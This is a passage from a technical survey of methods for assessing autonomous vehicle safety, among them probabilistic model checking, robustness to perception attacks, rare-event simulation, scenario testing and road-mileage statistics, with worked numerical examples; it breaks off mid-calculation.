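In a Markov decision process, all choices serve the same aim. When the car and the attacker both make choices and have opposite aims, the model becomes a stochastic game. In the turn-based version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. The software searches for a strategy for the car that satisfies the property whatever strategy the attacker uses.

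For example, if the car knows from its map that a junction is coming, it can approach at 14 m/s instead of 15. At 14 m/s it needs only 23.3 m to stop and covers 10.5 m between looks, so it gets a fourth look at 28.5 m. With a detection rate of 0.9 per look, the attacker's best reply gives a miss probability of 0.01 at 15 m/s and 0.001 at 14 m/s. The car should therefore choose 14 m/s, which makes the value of the game 0.001.

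Games can also represent road users who exploit the car's willingness to wait. A proof of collision avoidance leaves them out if they only delay the car, but the assessor can add a property about progress, for instance that the car crosses the junction within a minute with probability at least 0.95. If the model lets other drivers pull out in front of the car every time, the probability of crossing is zero, which doesn't help a designer, so the assessor has to limit what those drivers can do. If one driver in five leaves a usable gap, the car has a 95% chance of crossing by the time 14 drivers have passed. If drivers know the car will wait and only one in twenty leaves a gap, it takes 59 drivers to reach the same chance.

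A car can make faster progress by accepting smaller gaps, but this raises the risk of a collision. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe methods for handling several objectives together, which either find the best value of one objective while keeping the others within their limits or plot the whole trade-off.

### Looks that fail together

The main objection to all these calculations is that they are only as good as the states and probabilities the assessor puts in. The figure of 0.001 depends on the looks being independent, and a hidden common cause can make it badly wrong.

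Imagine that branches or dirt partly cover 2% of signs, and that each look detects a covered sign with probability only 0.2. The average detection rate over all signs is still 0.9, because each look detects a clear sign with probability 0.914. A test that measures only the average can't distinguish this from the original case. But the car misses a covered sign in all three looks with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and the overall probability of a miss is

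0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.0857³ ≈ 0.011

This is eleven times the first answer, and covered signs cause about 94% of the misses.

The chain went wrong because each look's chance of detecting the sign depends on whether earlier looks failed. The first look detects the sign with probability 0.9. If it fails, the sign is more likely to be covered, and the second look succeeds with probability 0.8. After two failures, the probability that the sign is covered has risen from 2% to 64%, and the third look succeeds with probability only 0.46. The state "third look to come" doesn't contain this information, so the model treats the third look as if it were the first.

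The remedy is to split each of the three states in two, one for clear signs and one for covered signs. But somebody has to identify the common cause and measure it. The 2% is part of the operational profile and varies from place to place. In a town where 5% of signs are covered, the same car would miss about 2.6% of all signs. An attacker who makes a sign as hard to read as a covered one creates a junction where the car fails to stop more than half the time.

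The car can't directly observe whether the sign ahead is covered, either, so it has to act on an estimated probability, such as the 64% above. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a version of the Markov decision process for this situation, in which the decision-maker sees an observation instead of the true state. These partially observable models are much harder to check. When a property has no time limit, no algorithm can settle every case, and the tools may only be able to give lower and upper bounds on the probability.

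### When the assessor knows the rates only roughly

One reply to the objection is to use ranges instead of exact probabilities. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range, and the model checker finds the worst combination of values within those ranges. If the assessor knows only that each look detects the sign with probability between 0.6 and 0.95, the probability of missing it in all three looks is 0.4³ = 0.064 in the worst case and about 0.0001 in the best. A property that holds in the worst case holds for every set of probabilities in the ranges.

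Test data can supply the ranges. If the camera detects the sign in 90 of 100 independent test looks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 0.82 to 0.95, and the worst-case probability of missing the sign in all three looks is about 0.0055. With 900 detections in 1,000 looks, the interval narrows and the worst case falls to about 0.0017.

Intervals account well for a shortage of data, but badly for something the model leaves out, such as the covered signs. With enough looks at randomly chosen signs, the interval narrows towards 0.9 and the calculated worst case approaches 0.001, while the true probability remains 0.011. A range that allows for the covered signs would have to include the third look's rate of 0.46. If the assessor gives every look a range of 0.45 to 0.95, the worst case is 0.166, which is safe to rely on but 15 times the true probability.

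Ranges of probabilities can also represent an attacker. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2022) considers an attacker who can change each vulnerable transition probability by at most a fixed amount. It calls a system robust if no such attack lowers the probability of the desired outcome by more than a stated tolerance. If the fixed amount is 0.1, an attacker can reduce detection in the stop-sign example from 0.9 to 0.8 per look. The probability that the car stops then falls by 0.007, from 0.999 to 0.992, so the car is robust if the tolerance is 0.01 but not if it is 0.005.

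Some attackers can only alter transitions already in the model, while others can add new ones. The second kind matters because people often build models by observing a system in normal use, where transitions that only an attacker would cause don't appear. In the stop-sign chain, a car that has recognised the sign always stops. An attacker who can make the car lose a recognised sign with probability 0.1, for example by falsifying data inside the vehicle, adds a new transition from "recognised" to "entered unstopped". The probability of failure then rises to about 0.101, even if the attacker doesn't interfere with the three looks.

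Oakley and colleagues also prove that, for an attacker with this kind of budget, checking robustness is equivalent to checking an interval model. Their method determines whether the system is robust and finds the most damaging attack, so engineers can tell which transitions most need protection. They tested it on two communication protocols and a simulated robot moving through a grid, but have yet to show that it works on vehicles. The budget is hard to justify. They suggest basing it on the attacker's physical limits or on how much someone could change without being noticed. But attackers use stickers, lasers and false data, and only experiments can establish how much a particular sticker lowers the detection rate. If it lowers the rate by 0.7, a guarantee for a budget of 0.1 doesn't apply.

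### Calculating before each move

A vehicle can run such calculations while it drives. *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for parking lots that combines two model checkers. The vehicle's decision system is a rational agent, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. At design time, one checker, MCMAS, tests whether the agent's rules, beliefs and actions are consistent and stable. During the drive, the agent generates several possible movements, the other checker, PRISM, calculates each one's probability of success, and the agent selects the one most likely to succeed.

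The division of work makes sense because contradictory rules are a fault in the program that engineers can remove before the car moves, while the chance of getting past a particular pedestrian depends on where that pedestrian is. The PRISM models use a finite set of locations but continuous time, which the researchers regard as a good compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation needed.

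The researchers ran the software in a simulator and on an electric Tata Ace. A parking lot is an easier setting than a street, and this one had printed markers to help the vehicle find free spaces. The researchers also say the language they used for the agent's rules is difficult to use for a vehicle meant to drive anywhere. At run time, PRISM calculates the probability of success in the scene that perception has described, so if an attacker has removed a pedestrian from that scene, the most dangerous movement may receive the highest probability. Any car with false sensor data would have the same limitation.

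### Building the perception model from test data

A model of the whole vehicle therefore needs a model of perception's errors, and it is difficult to build one that doesn't make the vehicle look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and tests it on an emergency braking system. In the test, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, brakes only while a neural network detects the obstacle, and must stay more than 5 m away.

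They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins because detection depends on distance. For each bin, they count how often the network detected the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval. Each interval needs a higher confidence level when there are more bins. If the assessor wants 95% confidence in the whole model and there are ten bins, each interval needs 99.5% confidence, so that the ten chances of error add up to at most 5%.

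The interval covers the average detection rate in the bin, but the rate may be higher at the near end than at the far end. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls across each bin, and widen the interval by that amount. They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the range PRISM calculates contains the true probability of safety. The proof assumes that the curve doesn't understate how much the detection rate varies within a bin, and that the model of the car's motion and control covers everything the car can do.

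Narrow bins have wide confidence intervals because each contains few data points. Wider bins contain more data, but detection changes more from one end of the bin to the other, so the widening step adds more.

To test the method, the researchers used the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They first drove towards it 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave them 181,000 data points for the perception model. They then made 500 runs with the braking system on, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of a crash in this set-up is between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The braking system is clearly poor, but the purpose of the test was to see whether the models could predict the probability of a crash.

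The full method's range contained the true probability at every bin width. Without the widening step, it did so only when the bins were narrow. An earlier approach, which treats the measured detection rates as exact, never did, so an assessor using it would have had a precise but wrong figure for the car's safety.

This is good evidence for intervals, with some limits. On the synthetic version of the task, where the researchers knew the true detection rates, they found the ranges quite conservative for wide bins. A very wide range may be correct but too vague to support a decision. The confidence intervals also treat the data points as independent, although all 181,000 come from 500 approaches to the same car, and images from a single approach probably resemble one another. Both sets of runs took place in the same simulator with nobody interfering, so the test doesn't cover a change in conditions.

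### Testing whether the model fits a new place

An assessor who measured perception in one town needs to know whether the model is still valid in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build an interval model from data, check it with PRISM, and then collect new perception data where the system will operate. For each state, they use the new data to calculate how plausible each set of error probabilities is. The fit is the probability that the true set falls inside the model's intervals, so a fit near 1 means the model very probably covers the new place.

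The final guarantee has two parts, as in "we are 90% confident that the model covers this environment, and if it does, the system is safe with probability at least 0.7". Separating the two figures is useful because the assessor needs a new model if the first is low, whereas the engineers need to improve the vehicle if the second is low.

The main experiment used a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting two barriers. It knows its own position but only estimates the target's. The researchers divided its square world into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. From the starting corner, PRISM guaranteed success with probability at least 0.69. They then tested the model's fit in the original environment and in ten others, where they had added a constant error to the agent's estimates:

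| Environment | Successful runs | Fit of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four trials | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten with added error | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0.0000 in each |

The test separated the two groups perfectly, but the added errors were large. They ranged from 2.45 to 3 units, while the agent only had to come within 2 units of the target to succeed. The researchers left out smaller errors because they couldn't establish whether environments with those errors lay outside the model. An attacker would be interested in these intermediate cases, where the error does some harm and the test may miss it.

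Peper and colleagues' method of combining results from separate states also suits natural changes better than attacks. They report the median across all states because they found the lowest value, though more cautious, too sensitive to states with little data. The median falls if fog affects perception everywhere, but it hardly moves if someone alters the sign at one junction, because only a few states change.

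Another difficulty is that validation compares the model with data from before the vehicle enters service. An attacker can wait until the assessors have left to alter a sign, and their data won't include the change. Validation is therefore a strong reply to doubts about whether a model suits a new town, but a much weaker one to the concern that people may change the town on purpose.

### Blocking actions when perception is unsure

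Another response is to let the vehicle act on its own uncertainty. A shield is a filter between the decision system and the controls that blocks any action too likely to lead to harm. Ordinary shields assume that the perception system describes the scene correctly. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their perception system reports a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, and the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

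The sets come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled test images to decide how large each set must be. If the assessor asks for 95%, the set contains the true state at least 95% of the time, as long as future images come from the same distribution as the test images. At a junction, a clear view might produce the set "stop sign" and a blurred view the set "stop sign or no sign". Holding speed is unacceptable if there is a stop sign, so the shield makes the car brake when the view is blurred.

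The researchers tested the idea on a simulated aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and divided the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states. At each step the aircraft could go left, right or straight on. The shield accounted for the risk over the next five steps, and the researchers used PRISM to calculate what happened over runs of up to 30 steps.

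The new shield generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than an ordinary shield, which treats perception as correct. But it could also leave the aircraft stuck, with no permitted action. When the required certainty was 95%, this rarely happened, and the aircraft completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% or 99.5%, the sets of possible states were larger, so fewer actions were acceptable in every state in the set, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

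Getting stuck may be harmless for an aircraft that can hand over to a pilot, but road users already exploit this weakness in self-driving cars in traffic. An attacker who can't hide a stop sign might still blur the camera's view enough to enlarge the set of possible labels and stop the car. An altered sign could also produce a confident wrong answer. If it clearly looks like something else, the set may leave out "stop sign", because the 95% guarantee doesn't cover images designed to mislead.

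Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over a whole run only for perfect perception, and leave imperfect perception for later work. Even the proved limit is loose. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.1, the limit for a run of n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.96 after 30 steps. A designer who wants a useful limit for a long drive has to set the permitted risk per action very low, which makes the vehicle more likely to get stuck.

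### The number of states

Each improvement to a model adds states. Recording the distance to the stop sign in 1 m steps up to 60 m, the car's speed in 1 m/s steps from 0 to 15, and whether the sign is clear or covered takes 60 × 16 × 2 = 1,920 states. Adding one other car, with its own distance and speed on the same scales, raises this to about 1.8 million, and adding a second raises it to nearly 1.8 billion. For simple properties, the computation needed to check a Markov decision process grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, so the main difficulty is the number of states. This problem kept König and colleagues from proving a motorway planner safe with more than a few other cars.

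Shields that work on sets of states grow even faster. For example, the taxiing aircraft's 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty sets. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calculating the shield only for the sets that occur during operation.

Coarser states save computing time but can make the answer useless. In the experiment with the agent and its target, Peper and colleagues could guarantee only a 0.036 probability of success when the tiles were 1 unit wide. With tiles 0.75 units wide, the guarantee for the same agent rose to 0.695, and the checking time rose from 7.8 to 15.4 seconds. With wide tiles, the model includes movements the agent would never make, and the model checker bases the guarantee on the worst of them.

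Although that agent needed only two coordinates, Peper and colleagues name scale as the most obvious limitation of their method. A city junction has pedestrians, cyclists, parked vans and changing light, so an assessor who wants an exact calculation must leave most of them out. The assessor can instead keep the detail and estimate the probability of failure by simulating many drives and counting how many end badly.

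## The case for estimating failure rates by simulating rare traffic events

An assessor can run a vehicle's full driving software in simulated traffic to estimate its failure rate, even though the software has far too many states to calculate that rate exactly. The assessor doesn't need to know how the software works inside, so the same test can be used for hand-written rules and a single learned network.

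*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) gives two more reasons for testing the whole system as a black box. Makers can keep their designs secret, so they are more willing to cooperate with regulators and outside testers. The test also covers faults that arise between components, which separate tests of each component would miss.

The simulated traffic has to resemble real traffic. Researchers therefore build a statistical model from recordings of human drivers. It assigns a probability to each starting arrangement of vehicles and to each thing a driver might do next, so it works as an operational profile that a computer can sample from. The failure probability is an average over this model:

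P(failure) = average of P(failure in run x), over runs x drawn from the traffic model

### Why plain sampling takes too long

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to simulate randomly drawn runs and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the vehicle fails with probability p on each run, an estimate with relative error ε takes about (1 − p)/(pε²) runs. For one failure per million runs and a relative error of 10%, that is about 100 million runs.

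The assessor needs that many runs because the estimate's precision depends on the number of failures. In 100 million runs, the vehicle fails about 100 times, and a count of 100 typically varies by its square root, which is 10, or 10%. Nearly all the other runs are uneventful. If each run lasts ten seconds, they add up to almost 32 years of driving.

### Sampling the dangerous runs more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate for their added frequency. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the vehicle under test fails in 1% of those runs. If it never fails otherwise, its failure probability per run is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

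The assessor now makes the car ahead brake hard in half the runs, which is 5,000 times as often as in natural traffic. Each run with hard braking therefore gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The assessor adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

| | Natural traffic | Hard braking in half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Runs with hard braking | 10,000 | 10,000 |
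| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated failure probability | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both columns contain the same number of hard-braking runs, so the estimates are equally precise. The saving comes entirely from leaving out uneventful runs.

The method works well only if the assessor knows roughly which situations cause failures. If the vehicle also fails in one ordinary run in a million, for a reason nobody has thought of, its true failure probability is about two in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 1% chance of including such a failure, so 99 times out of 100 the assessor will get about half the true value and see no sign that anything is missing. In the remaining case, one failure with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 101 in a million.

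This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, as long as every run that could end in failure has some chance of being selected. But an assessor usually makes the estimate only once. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs, instead of relying on an approximation that is accurate only for a very large number of them.

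### OpenPilot in simulated sun and rain

Norden and colleagues used these ideas to test OpenPilot, a motorway driver-assistance system made by Comma AI that a human driver supervises on the road. In each simulation, it shared about a kilometre of motorway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The researchers varied the weather and the other vehicles' starting positions and behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if OpenPilot crashed or came within 0.1 s of a collision.

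They used a method called multilevel splitting, which doesn't require knowing in advance which runs are dangerous. It starts with ordinary runs, discards the safest, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It repeats this until the runs reach the failure threshold. If each round keeps the most dangerous tenth and four rounds are enough, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures and used it for importance sampling.

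OpenPilot failed in an estimated one in 10,000 simulated runs, equivalent to once every 1,250 miles. Plain sampling would have needed about a hundred times as many simulations as splitting to reach the same precision. For events more common than about one in a thousand, though, plain sampling was more efficient.

One of the failures shows why it helps to run the whole system. Neither the perception software nor the planner had failed badly when judged separately, but together they caused a crash. Direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. But its average estimate of that position had moved forward. The planner relied on that average, gave too little weight to the uncertainty, and accelerated into the car.

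The 1,250-mile figure does not measure OpenPilot's crash rate on real roads. The simulation left out radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to help detect other vehicles, and the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention. The researchers also warn that no search method can correct for unrealistic graphics or an unrealistic model of human drivers.

### Training the surrounding traffic

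*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trains a neural network to decide when the surrounding traffic should do something dangerous. Most simulated vehicles behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network changes the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The study then weights each crash by how likely the same events would be in natural traffic.

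Weights become unstable in long runs because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice the other vehicles make. A vehicle that chooses every 0.1 s makes 100 choices in ten seconds. If each ratio is 10% above or below 1, the product can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving almost every choice at its natural probability, so that its ratio is exactly 1.

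The network also has to learn which moments matter, but almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from its training data, which in one experiment meant discarding more than 99% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data did not.

They measured how many runs it took to get a crash rate with a margin of error of 30%:

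| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per run | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The result for the simulated highway was checked against 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. The car crashed in about one run in 6 million in natural traffic and one in 310 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the rates agreed for each type of crash, within the precision of the experiment. This is strong evidence that the method gives the same crash rates as running the natural traffic model directly.

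The study is weaker evidence about driving on real roads. Its simulation included only moving vehicles and road layout, not factors such as weather. In the track tests, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, so its sensors had no physical vehicles to detect.

Feng and colleagues call the risky manoeuvres "adversarial", but nobody in their model is trying to cause a crash. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light. Such manoeuvres are rare in natural traffic, and the weights make them count only in proportion to how often they naturally occur.

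That matters when someone wants to cause a crash. If a person who knows the vehicle's weakness brakes hard in front of it in one run in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the failure probability in the earlier example rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The assessor can still use the finding that the vehicle fails in 1% of hard-braking runs, provided deliberate braking resembles the braking in the model. In Feng and colleagues' highway model, however, the other vehicles never brake harder than 4 m/s². The simulation therefore never includes a driver who brakes at 8 m/s², and weighting its runs differently cannot account for one.

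An assessor who doubts the scenario frequencies can leave them out. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that a crash rate is a sum over dangerous scenarios, each weighted by its probability, and proposes measuring the volume of the dangerous region instead. This measure doesn't change when somebody makes a rare scenario common. But it gives a very rare scenario as much weight as a daily one, and it doesn't measure how often the vehicle will crash.

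Two later projects build on the trained traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that uses this traffic to produce sequences of several unlikely events, which natural traffic would take an extremely long time to generate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part test that an independent organisation could give any self-driving vehicle. One half uses the trained traffic. The other resembles a driving-licence test, with set situations such as following a car or reacting to one that cuts in. They include this second half because failures of learned systems are hard to predict and can happen in routine driving. They cite a finding that more than 90% of self-driving vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

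The test also counts harm a vehicle causes by being cautious, for example when it brakes hard and the car behind runs into it. But it is meant for vehicles whose systems are working without errors, so it evaluates the choice of manoeuvre and does not cover attacks that falsify the sensor data.

### Searching for the most probable failure

Engineers who want to fix a vehicle need to see how it fails as well as how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

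maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ being a failure

Here s₀ to sₜ are the simulation's successive states, and a₀ to aₜ are the events the search selects, such as a pedestrian speeding up.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, a learning program chose how the pedestrians moved and how much error the sensors added. It lost points for every choice, and more points for less likely ones. If the run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. To score well, the program had to find the most likely pedestrian movements and sensor errors that would cause a collision.

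It succeeded because the car's simple driving rule ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The researchers say that this rule is unsafe and that they were testing the search, not the car.

A search for the most probable failure returns a single failure, whose probability can be much lower than the vehicle's total failure probability. Suppose the most probable failure has a probability of one in 10 million, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in 100 million. The vehicle then fails about once in 100,000 runs, and the search has found about 1% of the risk. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search also tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They found a wider variety by building knowledge about driving into the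 scoring.

Until recently, researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work and employs three of the paper's authors. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors shift where the truck perceives it to be. The errors grow with distance, and at 50 m the typical error along the road is 2 m.

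Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a standard textbook driving model crashed in 40% of its runs. This suggests that success on textbook models is weak evidence that a search will work on a commercial planner. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs. The second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Neither figure is a failure rate for the truck, because both methods chose errors to cause collisions.

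The method that found fewer collisions may be more informative, because its sensor errors were much more probable and its failures more varied. Adaptive stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern. In four of the nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, so the researchers attribute only the other five to the planner. They set the size of the errors as an upper limit for a sensor that meets its specification. An attacker isn't bound by that limit, and security testers look for disturbances that someone would choose on purpose.

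### Passing every scenario and still not knowing the risk

Much of the industry tests vehicles on selected scenarios. A scenario is a short driving situation, such as a car cutting in, and each test fixes details such as speeds, distances and weather. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, examine what an assessor can conclude from such tests. They propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario, which is the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. If the assessor sorts scenarios into types, this probability is:

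sum over all types of (share of driving × probability of failure in that type)

Suppose a vehicle fails in one of every 10,000 cut-ins and one of every million other scenarios. It fails about twice per million scenarios in a town where cut-ins make up 1% of scenarios, and about six times per million in a town where they make up 5%.

Test teams often decide when to stop by coverage, the share of scenario types or parameter ranges they have tested. The team in this example can reach 100% coverage by testing both types, but that figure is the same for both towns even though one has three times the risk. Coverage also depends on how the team divides continuous quantities such as speed into ranges, which is partly arbitrary.

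Zhao and colleagues show that selecting difficult scenarios finds only some faults faster than driving ordinary miles, real or simulated. They consider a vehicle with one fault, which engineers remove completely if a test reveals it. For example, suppose there are 100 scenario types and a budget of 10,000 tests. Scenario testing gives each type 100 tests, while mileage testing draws scenarios as they naturally occur. The fault causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of one type.

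| Share of driving in the faulty type | Failures caused by the fault | Chance that scenario testing finds it | Chance that mileage testing finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 scenarios | 63% | 10% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 scenarios | 63% | 99.995% |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the fault in the rare type, but mileage testing almost always finds the fault that would cause a hundred times as many failures. A team can therefore remove many faults without making the vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use.

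This argument for mileage testing is weaker against an adversary who can cause the rare type of event at will, because mileage testing will probably have missed the fault in the first row.

### Whether the simulator matches the road

All these estimates give the failure rate in the simulator, which can differ from the rate on the road. If the simulator assumes the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000 but the real rate is one in 5,000, the 20,000 weighted runs will give a precise estimate that is half the true value, and more runs won't correct it.

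*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. A simulator creates false confidence if driving in it is easier than on real roads, and false alarms if it produces failures that would not happen there. Earlier experiments found that simulated failures partly matched physical ones, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

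About three quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and the road, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. But only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator's images can become more lifelike while the simulated vehicle still brakes earlier or later than it would on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore object to treating greater realism alone as evidence that a vehicle that passes or fails in simulation would do the same on the road.

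Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the risk estimates directly. Their measure, Risk Estimation Fidelity, requires the simulated and real estimates of the failure probability to differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence. They illustrate it with invented numbers for near misses, a tolerance of 0.02 and a confidence level of 95%:

| Data | Near misses | Estimate | Confidence that the difference is within 0.02 |
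|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 scenarios | 0.034 | – |
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| First simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 0.029 | just over 95% |

In the example, the improved simulator passes a test that allows it to differ from the road data by 0.02. The assessor then runs it 50,000 times and estimates the simulator's near-miss probability at between 0.027 and 0.030. These runs don't make the estimate for the road equally precise, because the road data alone are compatible with anything from about 0.018 to 0.050 and the test leaves room for a difference between the simulator and the road.

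The measure also treats errors in both directions the same, although a simulator that misses real hazards is more dangerous than one that produces false ones. And two estimates can agree even if they come from completely different failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both points.

Rare failures are a more serious problem. If a vehicle crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly contain no crashes. Both estimates will be zero, so they will agree however poor the simulator is. Zhao and colleagues therefore want assessors to combine the comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and to repeat it as the vehicle accumulates real driving.

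## The case for judging by the record on the road

A vehicle on public roads meets situations that no test team planned for. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes several. Waymo issued a recall after some of its taxis drove into flooded streets. After one of its vehicles drove into an active emergency, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred because they failed to identify smoke. Engadget also mentions closed roads, construction zones and violations of school-bus rules.

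The road record includes situations that engineers might not think to simulate, such as a flooded street, in the proportions in which they actually occur. It also covers the whole service at once, including the sensors, the software, the remote staff and the reactions of other people. If drivers bully the car or somebody defaces a stop sign, any resulting crashes appear in the count, even if the assessor never wrote a threat model.

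Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that machine learning rules out most established assurance methods, which makes evidence from real operation more important.

### How far a vehicle must drive without a death

Suppose a vehicle causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The assessor chooses α, the chance they will accept that a vehicle this dangerous completes the distance by luck. Setting e^(−λn) equal to α gives:

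n = −ln(α) / λ

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.00, divided by the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published the figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it. ISO 21448 uses a rule of the same form to decide when validation driving can stop.

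The distance is shorter for more common events. The two injury rates below are human benchmarks that Waymo publishes for the streets where it operates:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

If one death occurs during the test, the calculation still works, but the 3.00 becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to 435 million miles.

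The 95% means that a vehicle as deadly as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death. To conclude instead that this particular vehicle is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers, the assessor would have to say what they believed before the test.

### Starting from a belief the assessor can defend

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible death rate. The assessor then raises the probability of the rates that predicted the test results well and lowers the probability of the others to get the posterior.

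Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new vehicle. Assessors often pick one that is mathematically convenient, and when few or no deaths occur in the test, their conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that they made up. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem in four steps, illustrated here with an example from Zhao and colleagues.

The assessor first states only the beliefs they can defend. In the example, a company tries to build a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. After studying the company's simulations and its verification of the safety subsystems, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded. They also assume that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

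Next, they consider every prior that fits these beliefs. The 90% may lie anywhere between the best possible rate and the company's goal, and the other 10% may lie anywhere above the goal.

They then look for the prior that is worst for the claim that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. This prior puts the whole 10% just above the human rate, because a car below that rate would satisfy the claim and a much deadlier car would probably have killed somebody during the test. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because an even safer car would be slightly more likely to have a clean record.

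Finally, they update this worst prior and report the result. After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is:

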